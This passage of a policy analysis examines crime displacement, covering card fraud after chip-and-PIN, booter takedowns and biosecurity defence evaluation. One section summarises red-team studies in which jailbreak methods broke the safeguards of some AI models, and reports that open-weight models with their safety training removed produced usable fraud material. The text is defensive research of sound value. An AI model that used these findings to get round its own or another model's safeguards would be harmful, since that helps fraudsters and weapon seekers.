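Criminals used to copy the data from a card's magnetic stripe onto a fake card and spend with it. A chip is much harder to copy, and a thief who steals the genuine card also needs the PIN. Neither the chip nor the PIN protects purchases in which the buyer gives the card details online, by phone or by post.

APACS, the banks' payments association, saw displacement almost immediately and believed that chips had forced fraudsters online. *Chip and PIN sends card fraud online in the UK* (2005), an article from the law firm Pinsent Masons, reports that remote fraud rose from £70.2 million in the first half of 2004 to £90.6 million in the first half of 2005, while card fraud as a whole fell from £252.6 million to £219.4 million. If APACS was right, the £20.4 million rise in remote fraud offset 38 percent of the £53.6 million fall in all other card fraud.

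The answer depends heavily on which years are compared. The table's earlier figures are from APACS, as printed by Electronic Payments International. The later industry figures come from *UK bank fraud up by 11% in 2012*, a post on the Cambridge security researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper, and from UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026). The last column is the rise in remote fraud since 2004 divided by the fall in all other card fraud over the same period.

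| Year | Counterfeit cards | Remote purchases | All card fraud | Share of the gain offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | £129.7m | £150.8m | £504.8m | |
| 2006 | £98.6m | £212.7m | £427.0m | 44% |
| 2008 | £169.8m | £328.4m | £609.9m | 245% |
| 2012 | £42.1m | £245.8m | £388.0m | 45% |
| 2016 | £36.9m | £432.3m | £618.1m | 167% |
| 2025 | £4.7m | £423.5m | £594.9m | 149% |

This table doesn't reliably show how much of the benefit was cancelled by displacement, because the calculation assumes that remote fraud would have stayed at its 2004 level if the banks had kept the magnetic stripe. An evaluator could use the table to argue that displacement was less than half the benefit or more than twice it.

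The 2008 figure is so high partly because counterfeiting had risen again. Criminals were copying British cards and using the copies in countries whose terminals still relied on the magnetic stripe. Counterfeit losses fell only after 2008, which the industry attributes to the spread of chip terminals abroad. Britain got the full benefit of chip technology only when other countries adopted it too, and a country that screens DNA orders while its neighbours don't is in much the same position.

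Remote fraud fell alongside counterfeit fraud. Between 2008 and 2010, counterfeit losses dropped from £169.8 million to £47.6 million and remote losses from £328.4 million to £226.9 million, according to PYMNTS's *Card fraud losses at lowest level since 2000*. If blocked counterfeiters were simply moving online, remote fraud should have risen fastest in those two years. The industry credits an extra password that banks had begun to require for online purchases. Light Blue Touchpaper accepts that the password helped, but points out that new terms made customers liable for some purchases that used it. The statistics leave out losses that banks refuse to refund, so part of the fall may have been losses shifted to customers.

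### How much more people were buying online

The rise in remote fraud looks much less alarming beside the growth of online shopping, which would be expected to increase such fraud even without displacement. APACS noted that online shopping in Britain grew from £6.6 billion in 2001 to £41.2 billion in 2008, an increase of 524 percent, while remote fraud grew by 243 percent. Remote fraud per pound of online shopping therefore fell by about 45 percent. This rate is rough because remote fraud includes phone and mail orders, and the comparison starts several years before chip cards, so it could hide a rise after they arrived.

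Payments Industry Intelligence's *Anti-fraud technology keeping UK card fraud losses at bay* reports that online spending more than doubled to £91 billion by 2013 while remote fraud fell to £301 million. Across all types of card fraud, losses were about 14p for every £100 spent in 2004, 12p in 2008 and 5.7p in 2025. Total losses are higher than before chip cards, but the share of card spending lost to fraud has fallen by more than half.

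Whether chips were worth buying depends on how losses compare with what they would have been without chips, given that spending would have grown anyway. Total losses show how much money criminals take each year. The total matters more for catastrophic attacks, because a society doesn't become more tolerant of mass killing when its economy grows.

### The American switch

American card companies adopted chips a decade later. From October 2015, a change in who paid for fraud gave shops a financial incentive to accept them. *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (Gerdes, Greene and Liu, 2018), a Federal Reserve study, reports that chip payments rose from 3.2 to 26.4 percent of in-person card spending in one year. In-person fraud fell from $3.68 billion to $2.91 billion, and remote fraud rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion.

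Before allowing for growth in spending, the rise in remote fraud more than cancelled the gain. Gerdes and colleagues also give the rate of fraud in each channel. In-person fraud fell from 12.17 to 9.34 cents per $100 spent, and remote fraud rose from 15.45 to 18.71 cents. Applying the 2015 rates to 2016 spending gives an estimate of the fraud that spending growth alone would have produced.

| Assumption about 2016 without chips | Saved in person | Added remotely | Offset |
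|---|---|---|---|
| Same losses as in 2015 | $0.77bn | $1.17bn | 152% |
| Same fraud per dollar as in 2015 | $0.88bn | $0.80bn | 90% |
| Same, but remote fraud per dollar keeps rising at its earlier pace | $0.88bn | $0.48bn | 54% |

The third row uses a trend from a later Kansas City Fed briefing by the economist Fumiko Hayashi. On the networks that carry most remote debit card payments, remote fraud was already rising by about 1.3 cents per $100 a year between 2013 and 2015. Applying a debit card trend to all cards is crude. In-person fraud had also been getting worse, which would make the true saving larger and the offset smaller. Gerdes and colleagues warn that two years of data support only limited inferences.

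Hayashi herself concludes that American debit cards did not see the surge in the rate of remote fraud that followed chips in many other countries. This may be because American companies already had fairly advanced tools against remote fraud by 2015, before chips closed the main route. Other countries had switched to chips in the early 2000s, when online shopping was too small to justify developing such tools.

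The other, less encouraging reason is that the defence may have blocked too little fraud to give fraudsters much reason to move. Hayashi (2025), in *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States*, found that for the same large class of debit payments, the counterfeit fraud rate did not fall after the switch and the overall in-person fraud rate rose. Many cards kept a magnetic stripe, and many shops never asked for a PIN. If the defence was this weak, we can't use these debit cards to estimate how many fraudsters would have moved if it had worked.

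Elsewhere, remote fraud looks more like a problem that banks were slow to address than a permanent opportunity for displaced criminals. In Australia, remote purchases rose from 52 percent of card fraud in 2009 to 77 percent in 2014. *Australian payments fraud details and data 2015* (2015), from the industry association AusPayNet, attributes this partly to criminals switching from counterfeiting to easier frauds and partly to the general growth of online crime. The remote fraud rate at Australian merchants later fell from 18.9 cents per $100 in 2017 to 13.3 cents in 2019, and the French rate fell from 31.4 cents in 2015 to 20.1 cents in 2019, according to the Kansas City Fed's *Remote Card Payment Fraud*.

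The remaining Australian fraud is concentrated overseas, where domestic protections don't apply. AusPayNet's *Fraud Statistics Jan – Dec 2024* (2025) reports that only 3 percent of spending on Australian cards took place overseas, but remote fraud there made up half of all card fraud. Some of it may have moved from Australian websites, but overseas sites could also have been riskier all along. A single year's figures aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

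An offset of roughly 40 to 90 percent in the first years seems plausible, though it could have been lower. That is higher than most estimates for burglary or car theft, which is to be expected because the substitute uses the same stolen account and needs no travel. The offset didn't last, because companies eventually protected the substitute too.

### From the computer to its user

After banks improved the protection of cards and online accounts, criminals could still try to deceive customers. British banks distinguish "unauthorised" fraud, which a criminal carries out without the account holder's consent, from "authorised" fraud, in which the criminal tricks the account holder into sending the money. UK Finance reports that between 2020 and 2025 unauthorised losses fell from £783.8 million to £703.4 million, while authorised losses rose by nearly twice as much, from £420.7 million to £576.4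 million.

Authorised fraud shows a similar pattern. Banks now check whether a payee's name matches the account, and they display warnings before a payment goes through. These measures can help when a criminal diverts a payment meant for someone else, such as a solicitor, but they help much less when the victim believes in a fake investment and wants to pay the person behind it. Diverted payments fell from over half of authorised fraud losses in 2020 to under a quarter in 2025, while losses to dishonest payees grew by 35 percent in 2025.

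This is reasonable evidence that fraud shifts towards deceiving people as systems become more secure, though it doesn't show that the same criminals switched methods. Investment and romance scams take a long time to come to light, so some of the losses recorded in 2025 occurred in earlier years. There is also no control group, because every large British bank introduced similar protections.

Remote card fraud is a more hopeful example. British banks now often ask customers to confirm an online purchase with a one-time passcode, and UK Finance says that criminals get round this by persuading customers to reveal the code. The number of cases more than doubled between 2016 and 2025, from 1.4 million to 3.2 million, yet total losses fell slightly because the average loss per case dropped from £300 to £132. UK Finance credits the extra checks with reducing the average loss. The checks may therefore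 have substantially reduced *k*, the harm of the attempts that remained, even though an evaluator who counted only cases would think they had failed.

### Closing down attack services

Police have also tried to block digital crime by removing the tools. "Booters" are websites that rent out denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Subscriptions start at a few dollars a month, and many customers are teenagers who want to knock an opponent out of an online game. They seem to be the kind of casual offenders who would give up when they meet an obstacle.

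In December 2022 American, British and Dutch police seized 49 web addresses belonging to the 48 largest booters, about half of those operating, and in May 2023 they seized 13 more. British police also set up fake booters that warned anyone who registered. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, tracked the effects using several independent records of attacks around the world. Some of these researchers had helped the police plan the operation, which gave them unusually good data and perhaps a stake in the result.

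The first wave of seizures cut the worldwide volume of attacks by 20 to 40 percent. The effect lasted about six weeks at most, and the second wave had little effect. Over half of the sites seized in the first wave came back, typically within a day. A reduction of 20 to 40 percent for six weeks prevents 2 to 5 percent of a year's attacks.

These records cover attacks from any source, so they already include attacks by customers who switched booters. They can't show how much of the recovery came from old customers finding a new site, sites returning under a new address, or new customers. The returning sites attracted 80 to 90 percent fewer visitors than before, so many customers must have gone elsewhere or stopped. Since the number of attacks recovered, either many customers went elsewhere or those who stayed attacked more often.

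Evidence on an earlier operation is mixed. Vu and colleagues report that researchers saw attacks fall for a few weeks after the FBI and its partners seized 15 booter sites in December 2018. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019), which measured traffic at three large internet networks, found that the seizures had no significant effect on the attack traffic that reached victims.

Search advertisements cost much less than seizures, and their effect seems to have lasted longer. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought advertisements telling people who searched for booters that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for those six months while attacks on other countries continued to rise, and the effect disappeared soon after the advertisements ended. The advertisements discouraged customers from attacking anyone, whereas a seizure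 closed one of many nearly identical services and left its customers as willing to attack as before.

Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* (2025) argues that it would be a success, even if attacks continued, for booters to become niche services for committed criminals instead of easy tools for teenagers. That standard is sensible for a nuisance crime in which casual users do much of the damage, but it would offer little reassurance about a weapon of mass harm, where the main danger comes from the few committed users.

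### Repairing software with AI

Most defences of computer systems try to remove weaknesses, not offenders. A programmer finds a flaw and writes a repair (a "patch"), and the owners of affected machines install it. AI can now do much of the first two steps. In August 2025 DARPA, the American military's research agency, finished a two-year competition in which automated systems found and repaired both flaws the organisers had planted in widely used open-source software and some real ones.

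Whether this prevents attacks or redirects them depends partly on how many other flaws an attacker could use. Suppose defenders have repaired a share *f* of the flaws that matter, and an attacker is able to discover *m* of them. If the two searches are independent, the chance that at least one of the attacker's flaws still works is

1 − *f*^*m*.

If 90 percent of flaws have been repaired, an attacker who can find only one flaw has a 10 percent chance that it is unrepaired. An attacker who can find ten has a 65 percent chance that at least one is unrepaired, and would use that one instead of the repaired ones. Repairing 99 percent lowers the second attacker's chance to about 10 percent. Against a capable attacker, then, the last few repairs reduce the risk far more than the first ones, and a programme that fixes thousands of flaws may show little effect until it is nearly complete.

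AI could raise both *m* and *f*, because models that find flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. The two searches would probably overlap, since similar tools tend to find similar flaws, so whoever searches first would have an advantage.

A repair also protects only the machines whose owners install it. Attackers who meet a repaired system may change targets, by looking for a system that hasn't been updated, or change methods, by going through a supplier with access or deceiving an employee. The British fraud figures give reason to worry about deception, but bank customers are a special case because they can send money directly to a criminal. A power company employee usually can't hand over the grid that directly, so better software should leave attackers with fewer good alternatives there.

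To find out, an evaluator would need to count intrusions by method of entry, record the damage each caused, and compare organisations that repaired quickly with similar ones that did not. Shares alone could mislead, as with deadly terrorist attacks, because deception's share of intrusions would rise if other kinds became rarer, even if attackers used deception no more often than before.

### Uneven safeguards on AI models

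Companies that offer AI models over the internet train them to refuse dangerous requests. The companies also filter inputs and outputs, and can close the accounts of people who keep trying. The weakest-supplier objection to DNA screening applies to these safeguards too. It is stronger here in one respect, because a person who is refused can try another company's model within minutes.

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, written for the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) worry that people stopped by one model could "shop around" for another. In July 2026 they tested flagship models from four companies on requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives and computer attacks. They tried 1,000 randomly assembled ways of getting past the safeguards and 500 designed by experts. They counted a general failure of the safeguards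 whenever one of these methods worked for more than three quarters of the requests in at least one area.

They found no general failures in two of the models and dozens or hundreds in the other two, depending on the model and on whether experts had designed the attempts. The estimated cost of finding a general failure differed more than a hundredfold between the models.

Protection also varied by subject. The experts found no general failures in biology in one company's new model, after finding ten in its predecessor, but the new model did no better in the other subjects and did worse in some. A company can evidently strengthen its safeguards where it considers the danger greatest without improving the rest. That is defensible if biological weapons are by far the worst threat, but it leaves the model open to someone willing to use explosives instead.

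A model that passed may still be vulnerable, because Timm and colleagues tested only fixed, widely accessible methods and left out those that adapt to a particular model. They also measured whether the models complied, not whether an amateur could have used the answers. Several of the companies have since replaced the tested models, so the ranking may be out of date. The study shows that someone willing to switch models had better and worse options, which is a condition for displacement, but it did not observe whether any attackers switched.

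Publishing the results raises a problem similar to that of public lists of certified DNA suppliers, because attackers can use a ranking of safeguards to find the weakest. But secrecy would achieve less here, because anyone can test several models in an afternoon and see immediately which ones refuse, whereas a DNA customer may not know that a supplier has passed on a report. Timm and colleagues shared the full transcripts only with the affected companies, and say that those companies could prevent the failures with methods their competitors already use and have described publicly. If they are right, embarrassing the weaker companies into catching up is probably worth the additional publicity for their weaknesses.

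Even when protection is uneven, a person who tries several companies gives each of them a chance to notice, as with DNA suppliers. This obstacle would be more useful if the companies told each other what they saw. Otherwise, someone banned by one company arrives at the next as a new customer.

### Help with fraud

For less extreme crimes, *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) gives figures on what a person would gain by switching. Mai, Gausen and colleagues, who work at the British government's AI Security Institute, took advice from law enforcement and wrote sequences of requests for help with romance scams, identity theft and impersonating company executives. They put these to 14 models released in 2024 and 2025, in 20,088 differently configured evaluations, and graded every answer from 1 (a refusal) to 6 (a tool that could carry out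 the crime almost by itself).

Of the answers, 88.5 percent scored 1 or 2 for practical usefulness, meaning the model refused or gave only generic information. Another 5.6 percent scored at least 4, the level at which a criminal could use the material immediately. Two of the models had been altered to remove their safety training. Both were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their parameters and run them without the developer's controls. These two gave ready-to-use material in 22.5 percent of their answers. If every version of a model received the same number of requests, the rate for the other twelve would be about 4.4 percent.

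The choice of model affected practical usefulness more than any other factor in the study. Larger and newer models were not generally more helpful. An altered model with 8 billion parameters, among the smallest in the study, had the highest predicted score. For writing a false dating profile, a small model that agrees to help is evidently more useful than a large one that refuses.

This supports the view that safeguards on the best models mostly redirect fraudsters. It also suggests that the alternatives were poor, since even the altered models failed to produce ready-to-use material more than three quarters of the time. Both findings need some caution because another AI model did the grading, the requests covered only text, and Mai and colleagues expect that more sophisticated efforts would have got more help out of the guarded models. They also had no comparison with criminals using an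 ordinary search engine. The models are at least a year old, long enough in this field for the absolute level of help to have changed considerably.

### The open-weight argument

Even if every company with a closed model adopted excellent safeguards, people could still download an open-weight model and remove its safety training, which others have shown is possible. Critics conclude that guarding the leading models only redirects misuse. They can add that the shift to open-weight models makes matters worse in one way, because a developer can see and report suspicious requests on its own service but can't see what happens on a stranger's computer. A company can also fix a weak safeguard on a model it runs itself, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once thousands of people have copied it.

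Defenders of safeguards reply that the substitute is less capable. In late 2026 the best open-weight models are some months behind the leading closed ones, so an attacker who has to use one may not have the capabilities the attack requires. In the formula, this is a claim about *k*, the expected harm of the alternative, and it can be true even if every blocked person switches (*d* = 1).

How much a gap of some months is worth depends on how quickly the danger is growing. Suppose an attacker's chance of success doubles every *T* months as models improve, and the unguarded models are *g* months behind. If everybody switches and a successful attack does the same damage either way, the share of the expected harm that safeguards prevent is

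1 − 2^(−*g*/*T*).

If the chance of success doubles every year, a six-month gap means that safeguards prevent 29 percent of the harm. If it doubles every three months, they prevent 75 percent, so the same gap prevents more harm when progress is faster. If the chance has stopped growing because models have been good enough for the task for years, the safeguards prevent nothing.

The two sides may therefore both be right, but about different crimes. A small altered model has already written usable material for scams, so a stronger model's refusal probably does little to hinder a fraudster. The argument for delay is stronger for tasks that only the newest models can help with. The most likely examples are helping an amateur with a biological weapon and finding an unknown flaw in well-tested software. Even for these tasks, the general lag of open-weight models is only a rough guide, because they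 might be closer behind in programming than in laboratory work, or the reverse. A person with some expertise may also need less help from a model.

Safeguards on closed models can delay attackers by some months, but they can't permanently prevent any particular attack, because each new ability eventually reaches models that anyone can run. During the delay, defenders can use a stronger model than people who depend on unguarded ones. In software, they can find and repair a flaw before the weaker models are able to find it. The delay is wasted if owners take longer than that to install the repair, and hospitals and power companies are often among the slowest because they can't easily switch their machines off.

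## Judging a defence when attacks are too rare to count

British banks could see within a year that some card fraud had moved online, because they had so many cases to count. Governments will probably never have such figures for attacks that could kill very large numbers of people, so comparing the number of attacks before and after a defence was introduced would mostly mean comparing zero with zero.

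In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) calculate the expected yearly harm from each pathway by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm if it does. For computer attacks, analysts can correct a bad estimate using breach reports and controlled tests. For biological attacks, they cannot observe any of the three quantities. Experts can still estimate them carefully, but nobody can check the answer against past attacks.

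### What quiet years prove

If attacks happen at random, at an average rate of *r* a year, the chance that *n* years pass without one is e^(−*rn*). This chance falls to 5 percent when *rn* is about 3, so after *n* years without an attack, the 95 percent upper bound on the yearly rate is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Years without an attack | Upper bound on the yearly rate | Equivalent to one attack every |
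|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 | 3 years |
| 25 | 0.12 | 8 years |
| 50 | 0.06 | 17 years |
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 333 years |

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations. Surgeons can lower the bound by operating on a few hundred more patients, but governments can't wait a few hundred more years to lower theirs. The rule also assumes a constant rate, and AI may already have changed the rate of attacks.

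Showing that a defence changed the rate is harder still. Suppose the yearly chance of an attack was 1 percent and a new defence may have halved it. The chance of ten years without an attack is about 90 percent if the defence did nothing and 95 percent if it worked. Someone who started with even odds that it worked should be about 51 percent confident after ten such years. If there was one attack in that time, they should still be about 34 percent confident, though a public inquiry would probably treat the attack as proof that the defence failed.

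Using the upper bound as an estimate is also a mistake. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) discuss a new X-ray contrast agent that had caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8 percent, although the older agent was known to cause reactions in only 0.15 percent of patients. When they combined the data from the 167 patients with reasonable expectations based on the older agent, their average estimate was 0.022 percent, about one-eightieth of the bound.

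Winkler and colleagues warn that a cautious input can produce a less cautious conclusion. This is a particular problem with displacement, because a high estimate of the danger from the blocked route strengthens the case for a defence, while a high estimate for the alternative route weakens it. An analyst therefore can't ensure a cautious conclusion by overestimating either danger.

### The break-even test

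An analyst who can't observe the result can still work out what would have to be true for a defence to do more harm than good. Call the blocked route A and the alternative B. As before, *d* is the share of blocked attempts that move to B. Now let *s* be the chance that an attempt succeeds and *h* the harm from a success (earlier, *h* meant the expected harm of an attempt). Blocking A helps if

*d* × *s*B × *h*B < *s*A × *h*A.

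The number of attempts, which nobody knows, cancels out, and so does the share of attempts that the defence stops. Both still affect the size of the gain, and therefore whether it justifies the cost. The success rates should be those of the people the defence stops. A crude defence may stop mostly careless attackers who would have failed anyway, in which case *s*A is lower than the average for the route.

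In the first of two invented cases, each attempt by route A has a 2 percent chance of killing 100,000 people, or 2,000 expected deaths. Each attempt by route B has a 20 percent chance of killing 100 people, or 20 expected deaths. If a defence blocks A and every attacker switches to B, expected deaths fall by 99 percent. But successful attacks become ten times as common, so a government that judged the defence by counting successful attacks would conclude that it had backfired. The defence would do net harm only if attackers made more than 100 attempts by route B for each blocked attempt by route A.

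In the second case, a successful attack by either route would kill 10,000 people, but attempts succeed 2 percent of the time by route A and 3 percent by route B. The expected toll is therefore 200 deaths per attempt at A and 300 per attempt at B.

| Share that moves to B (*d*) | Expected deaths per blocked attempt | Change from 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75 | −125 |
| 0.50 | 150 | −50 |
| 0.67 | 200 | 0 |
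| 0.75 | 225 | +25 |
| 1.00 | 300 | +100 |

The gain disappears once *d* exceeds two thirds, which is inside the range of 0.25 to 0.75 suggested earlier as a starting point.

Attackers may choose A first even when B would do more harm, as in the second case. They may find A cheaper or more familiar, or they may be wrong about the odds, as Aum Shinrikyo seems to have been about its first weapon. An attacker who knew the odds and cared only about doing as much harm as possible would have chosen B to begin with, and blocking that first choice would reduce the harm. This is a reason to treat the second case as less likely, unless there is some reason to think attackers underrate B.

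In practice, nobody could tell a 2 percent chance of success from a 3 percent chance for an attack that has never happened. If *s*B could be anywhere from 1 to 9 percent, the break-even value of *d* could be anywhere from 2 to 0.22. At 2 the defence helps even if everyone switches, while at 0.22 it usually does harm. The test is most useful when the routes differ by a large factor. When they are close, it mainly shows that neither answer deserves much confidence.

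If attackers have several alternatives, the analyst should add up *d* × *s* × *h* for all of them. An unlikely switch can dominate the total. If 1 percent of blocked attackers turned to something 100 times as harmful, they would cancel the entire gain.

### Deterrence, delay and arrests

A defence also affects people who never attempt A because they expect to fail. Deterring one of them prevents as much expected harm as blocking an attempt, but that person might choose B instead. Morral and Jackson (2009), in *Understanding the Role of Deterrence in Counterterrorism Security*, call this "risk transfer" and note that the new target may be one the defender values highly. Deterred people therefore need a separate value of *d*, which may differ from the value for people who have already tried and failed. It is even harder to estimate because nobody sees deterred people decide.

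*A Framework for Estimating the Value of Deterrence* (John, Dillon and colleagues, 2022) uses invented figures for sniffer dogs at an airport to separate deterrence from interception. Without dogs, the yearly chance of an attack is 5 percent with explosives and 5 percent with firearms, and the expected loss is $44.3 million. With dogs, the chance falls to 1 percent for explosives and 4 percent for firearms, security staff intercept more of the remaining attacks, and the expected loss is $8.6 million. The dogs therefore reduce the expected loss by $35.7 million a year, before subtracting their own cost.

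Deterrence alone would have saved $28.2 million, and better interception alone $25.5 million. Adding these figures would overstate the benefit by half, because staff can't intercept an attack that the dogs have already deterred. A defence can also reduce losses even when it displaces some attacks. If everyone who gave up on explosives had used a firearm instead, and the other firearm attacks had continued, the dogs would still have saved about $28 million.

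John and colleagues point out that defenders can usually estimate interception from data about the equipment and the target. To estimate deterrence, defenders need a theory of what the attacker sees, wants and fears. A sensible first step is therefore to work out whether a defence passes the break-even test without any deterrence.

Delay and arrests both reduce *d*. In the second invented case, suppose 80 percent of blocked attackers would move to B immediately if they could. The expected toll would be 240 deaths, 40 more than before the defence. Now suppose B takes an extra year to prepare, and each month 5 percent of those still involved lose interest or fall out with one another. After a year 54 percent would be left, so *d* falls to 0.43 and the toll to 130. If the police also arrest 30 percent of the blocked attackers at the start, *d* falls to 0.30 and the toll to about 91, less than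 half the 200 deaths expected before the defence.

Refusals won't always lead to arrests. If a system rejects a request without reporting it, the police have nothing to investigate, and a report helps only if somebody follows it up. Delaying attackers can also help less than it seems to if they use the time to improve their plans.

Attackers can also respond without changing routes. *Adaptation by Intelligent Adversaries to Defensive Measures* (Jackson, Frelinger and colleagues, 2018) lists hiding from a defence, avoiding it, attacking it and putting up with its effects, as well as switching methods or targets. If more attackers get past the defence, *d* can stay the same while the benefit shrinks, so an estimate made when a defence begins needs regular revision.

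### What can be measured instead

**Coverage** is the easiest thing to measure. Government inspectors can check it, and the screening model discussed earlier suggests that it makes a large difference. But an average gives every supplier equal weight, and a determined attacker needs only one that isn't covered. Gaps in coverage may also be hard to see. Batalis (2024), in *Anticipating Biological Risk*, explains that American oversight of biological research mostly depends on federal funding, so officials know less about other research and have less control over it.

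**Independent tests** show whether a defence works where it is in place. The rule of three can give a tighter bound here than it does for real attacks, because testers can make many more attempts. If a supplier stops all 30 test orders, its true failure rate could still be as high as 10 percent, but if it stops all 300, the bound falls to 1 percent. The results may still mislead, because attackers may use methods the testers haven't thought of, and a supplier that recognises a test may take more care than usual.

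*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how an AI company could turn test results into an estimate of risk. Hired testers try to get harmful requests past the safeguards, and the company records how long they take. It then combines those times with experts' estimates of how long an attacker would persist and how the chance of success grows with effort. This improves on reporting that a model refused most requests. But the example considers only novices with less than $30,000 who follow a single pathway. Anyone who gives up on that pathway drops out of the calculation, even if they start on another. The example also leaves out society's ability to withstand an attack.

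**Flagged orders** come from real customers, but they are weak evidence of what those customers intend. Edward You, who represented the FBI when the US government drew up its 2010 screening guidance, recalls in Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) that the participants asked what people were ordering and with what intent. They did much less about the second question. Flagged orders could rise because of more attackers, more legitimate research or more sensitive software, and could fall because attackers gave up or learned to avoid attention. The number of repeat attempts after a refusal would be more informative, since it bears directly on *d*.

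**Reported attempts** are closer to the outcome that matters. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites a tally of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, about one a year. Only the anthrax letters of 2001 caused deaths, and the wider record includes many hoaxes and threats. *From pandemics to preparedness* counts 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019, so the total depends on definitions. At one incident a year, a defence that halved the rate would reduce a decade's total from about ten to five, a drop that chance could easily produce. Small incidents may also be a poor guide to large ones, because the people behind them have different aims and abilities.

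That leaves **expert forecasts**, which can estimate the risk of catastrophe directly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median forecast from 46 experts was a 0.3 percent yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The figure rose to 1.25 percent in a scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to produce a live influenza virus. It fell to 0.4 percent if, in that same scenario, AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

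These experts expected the two measures to remove about nine tenths of the added risk. The question covered epidemics from any source, so their answer should already allow for attackers who switch to another biological route. Their answer also covers laboratory accidents, but not attackers who switch to a different kind of attack.

Experts have been wrong about things that could be checked. Most of them thought that AI wouldn't match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030, but a model did so within months of the survey. They then overestimated how much AI would help people with practical work. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of a trial in which 153 novices, some helped by language models available in mid-2025, attempted three laboratory tasks.

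| Who completed all three tasks | Median forecast | Virologists' forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices with the internet only | 12% | 30% | 6.6% |
| Novices with the internet and AI | 27% | 40% | 5.2% |

The difference between the two groups of novices could easily be chance, and today's much stronger models might help more. Virologists made the worst forecasts, and generalists with a record of accurate predictions made the best. When the same 77 people estimated the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, the middle half of their answers ran from 0.005 to 1 percent, a 200-fold range.

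Disagreement this large can decide whether a defence looks worth buying. Suppose a defence costs $100 million a year and, after accounting for displacement, removes 30 percent of the risk of an outbreak that would cost $1 trillion. It pays for itself if the yearly risk is above 0.033 percent. The median forecast of 0.3 percent is nine times that threshold, but the 25th-percentile forecast is far below it.

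### Defences that work on any route

Route-independent defences, such as vaccines, clean indoor air, early detection and rapid response, avoid much of this uncertainty. In the second invented case, a measure that cuts deaths from either route by 30 percent prevents 60 expected deaths per attempt at A and 90 per attempt at B, so the analyst can conclude that it helps without knowing *d*.

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues think it is unrealistic to rely on prevention alone. They propose monitoring sewage across the United States, using genetic sequencing that can detect unfamiliar pathogens, and keeping hospitals ready to start clinical trials. They also want prototype vaccines for the most worrying families of viruses, and the capacity to supply tests, treatments and protective equipment quickly. Cleaning the air with better ventilation, filters or ultraviolet lamps has the further advantage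 of working before anyone has identified the disease.

They argue that such preparation would itself deter attackers, who would have less reason to expect an attack to succeed or spread. Batalis makes a similar argument about detecting outbreaks and tracing their source. Deterrence seems plausible for a group that wants a particular political result, but less so for someone who would be satisfied with any deaths. In either case, this is a prediction, and there is no record of attacks to test it against.

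These defences also work against natural outbreaks, so the case for them doesn't depend entirely on a tiny attack rate that nobody can verify. Covid-19 caused at least 7 million reported deaths and, by the International Monetary Fund's estimate, about $13.8 trillion in lost output through 2024. Evaluators can also measure results in ordinary years, such as how many people catch influenza in buildings with cleaner air, or how quickly a monitoring system detects a new strain.

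But defences are route-independent only to a degree. A vaccine may protect against only one virus or a group of related ones, and clean air helps only against airborne diseases. Neither would limit the damage from an attack on a power grid, where the equivalent defences are backups, spare equipment and staff who can run the system by hand. If biological attacks became much less effective, some attackers might turn to another kind of weapon, so displacement could still occur between kinds of weapon rather than between biological routes.

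The larger drawbacks are cost and time. Pathogens multiply by themselves, but defence against them is, in the words of Sherwood-Randall and colleagues, "diffuse, resource-intensive, and reactive". Clean air requires changes in a great many buildings, far more than the several hundred DNA suppliers involved in screening. Covid-19 vaccines were the fastest ever developed and still took most of a year. Much of what the Harvard report recommends doesn't yet exist, including a national monitoring system with required detection times, an emergency authority for clinical trials and a multi-year fund to pay for early warning. AI may speed up some of the work, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) proposes AI-enabled pathogen surveillance as one priority.

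Blocking particular routes can reduce the risk while this work goes on. At a yearly risk of 0.3 percent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years is about 3 percent. A defence that halves the risk, even after counting attackers who switch routes, lowers that chance to about 1.5 percent. The ten-year reduction still holds if attackers learn to get around the defence in the eleventh year. But the argument depends on somebody using the ten years to do this work. A government that puts off buying vaccines because it has screening could end the decade no better protected than it began.

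Combining the two approaches doesn't by itself make a bad blocking measure worthwhile. If better medical care reduces deaths from A and B by the same percentage, both sides of the break-even test shrink by that percentage and the critical value of *d* doesn't change. It rises only if the care protects people better against B than against A. An analyst should therefore test the blocking measure on its own before adding it to a package.

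### A checklist for one proposal

The proposed American law requiring all DNA suppliers to screen, whoever the buyer is, can serve as an example.

1. **Define what the measure adds.** The November 2026 policy already covers buyers with federal life sciences funding, so the law should get credit only for the additional orders it causes suppliers to screen.
2. **List the easiest alternatives.** Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 12* advises planners to look for changes that are easy for offenders, and to block or at least monitor them. Here the closest alternative is a foreign supplier that doesn't screen. Others are a different kind of attack and giving up.
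3. **Set a range for *d*.** It should be high for switching suppliers. For a different kind of attack, the earlier range of 0.25 to 0.75 is a reasonable start, rising to 1 for an organised group that already has the skills.
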